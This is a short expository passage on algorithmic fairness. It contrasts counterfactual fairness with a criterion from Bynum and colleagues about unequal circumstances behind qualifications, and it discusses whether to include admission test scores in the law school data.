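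This differs from counterfactual fairness in two ways. A coin flip always satisfies counterfactual fairness, but it can fail here because the unfairness lies in how people came by their qualifications. It also doesn't matter here whether age caused the unequal circumstances or was merely associated with them. Bynum and colleagues included an arrow from age to circumstances only because it was a convenient way to create an association, and they note that this choice doesn't affect their results.

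A criterion that no predictor can satisfy shows that the remedy has to come earlier, for example through better access to training, but it doesn't help a designer choose between predictors. The designer can also decide that the difference in qualifications is morally acceptable and remove that qualification from S. Predictors that ignore both the qualification and the age-related circumstances can then satisfy the criterion.

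That decision matters a lot in the law school data. When Bynum and colleagues included admission test scores in S, all four predictors they tried failed, including random decisions and a counterfactually fair predictor based on residuals. Whether to include the scores depends on whether the racial gap in them is acceptable, regardless of its cause.
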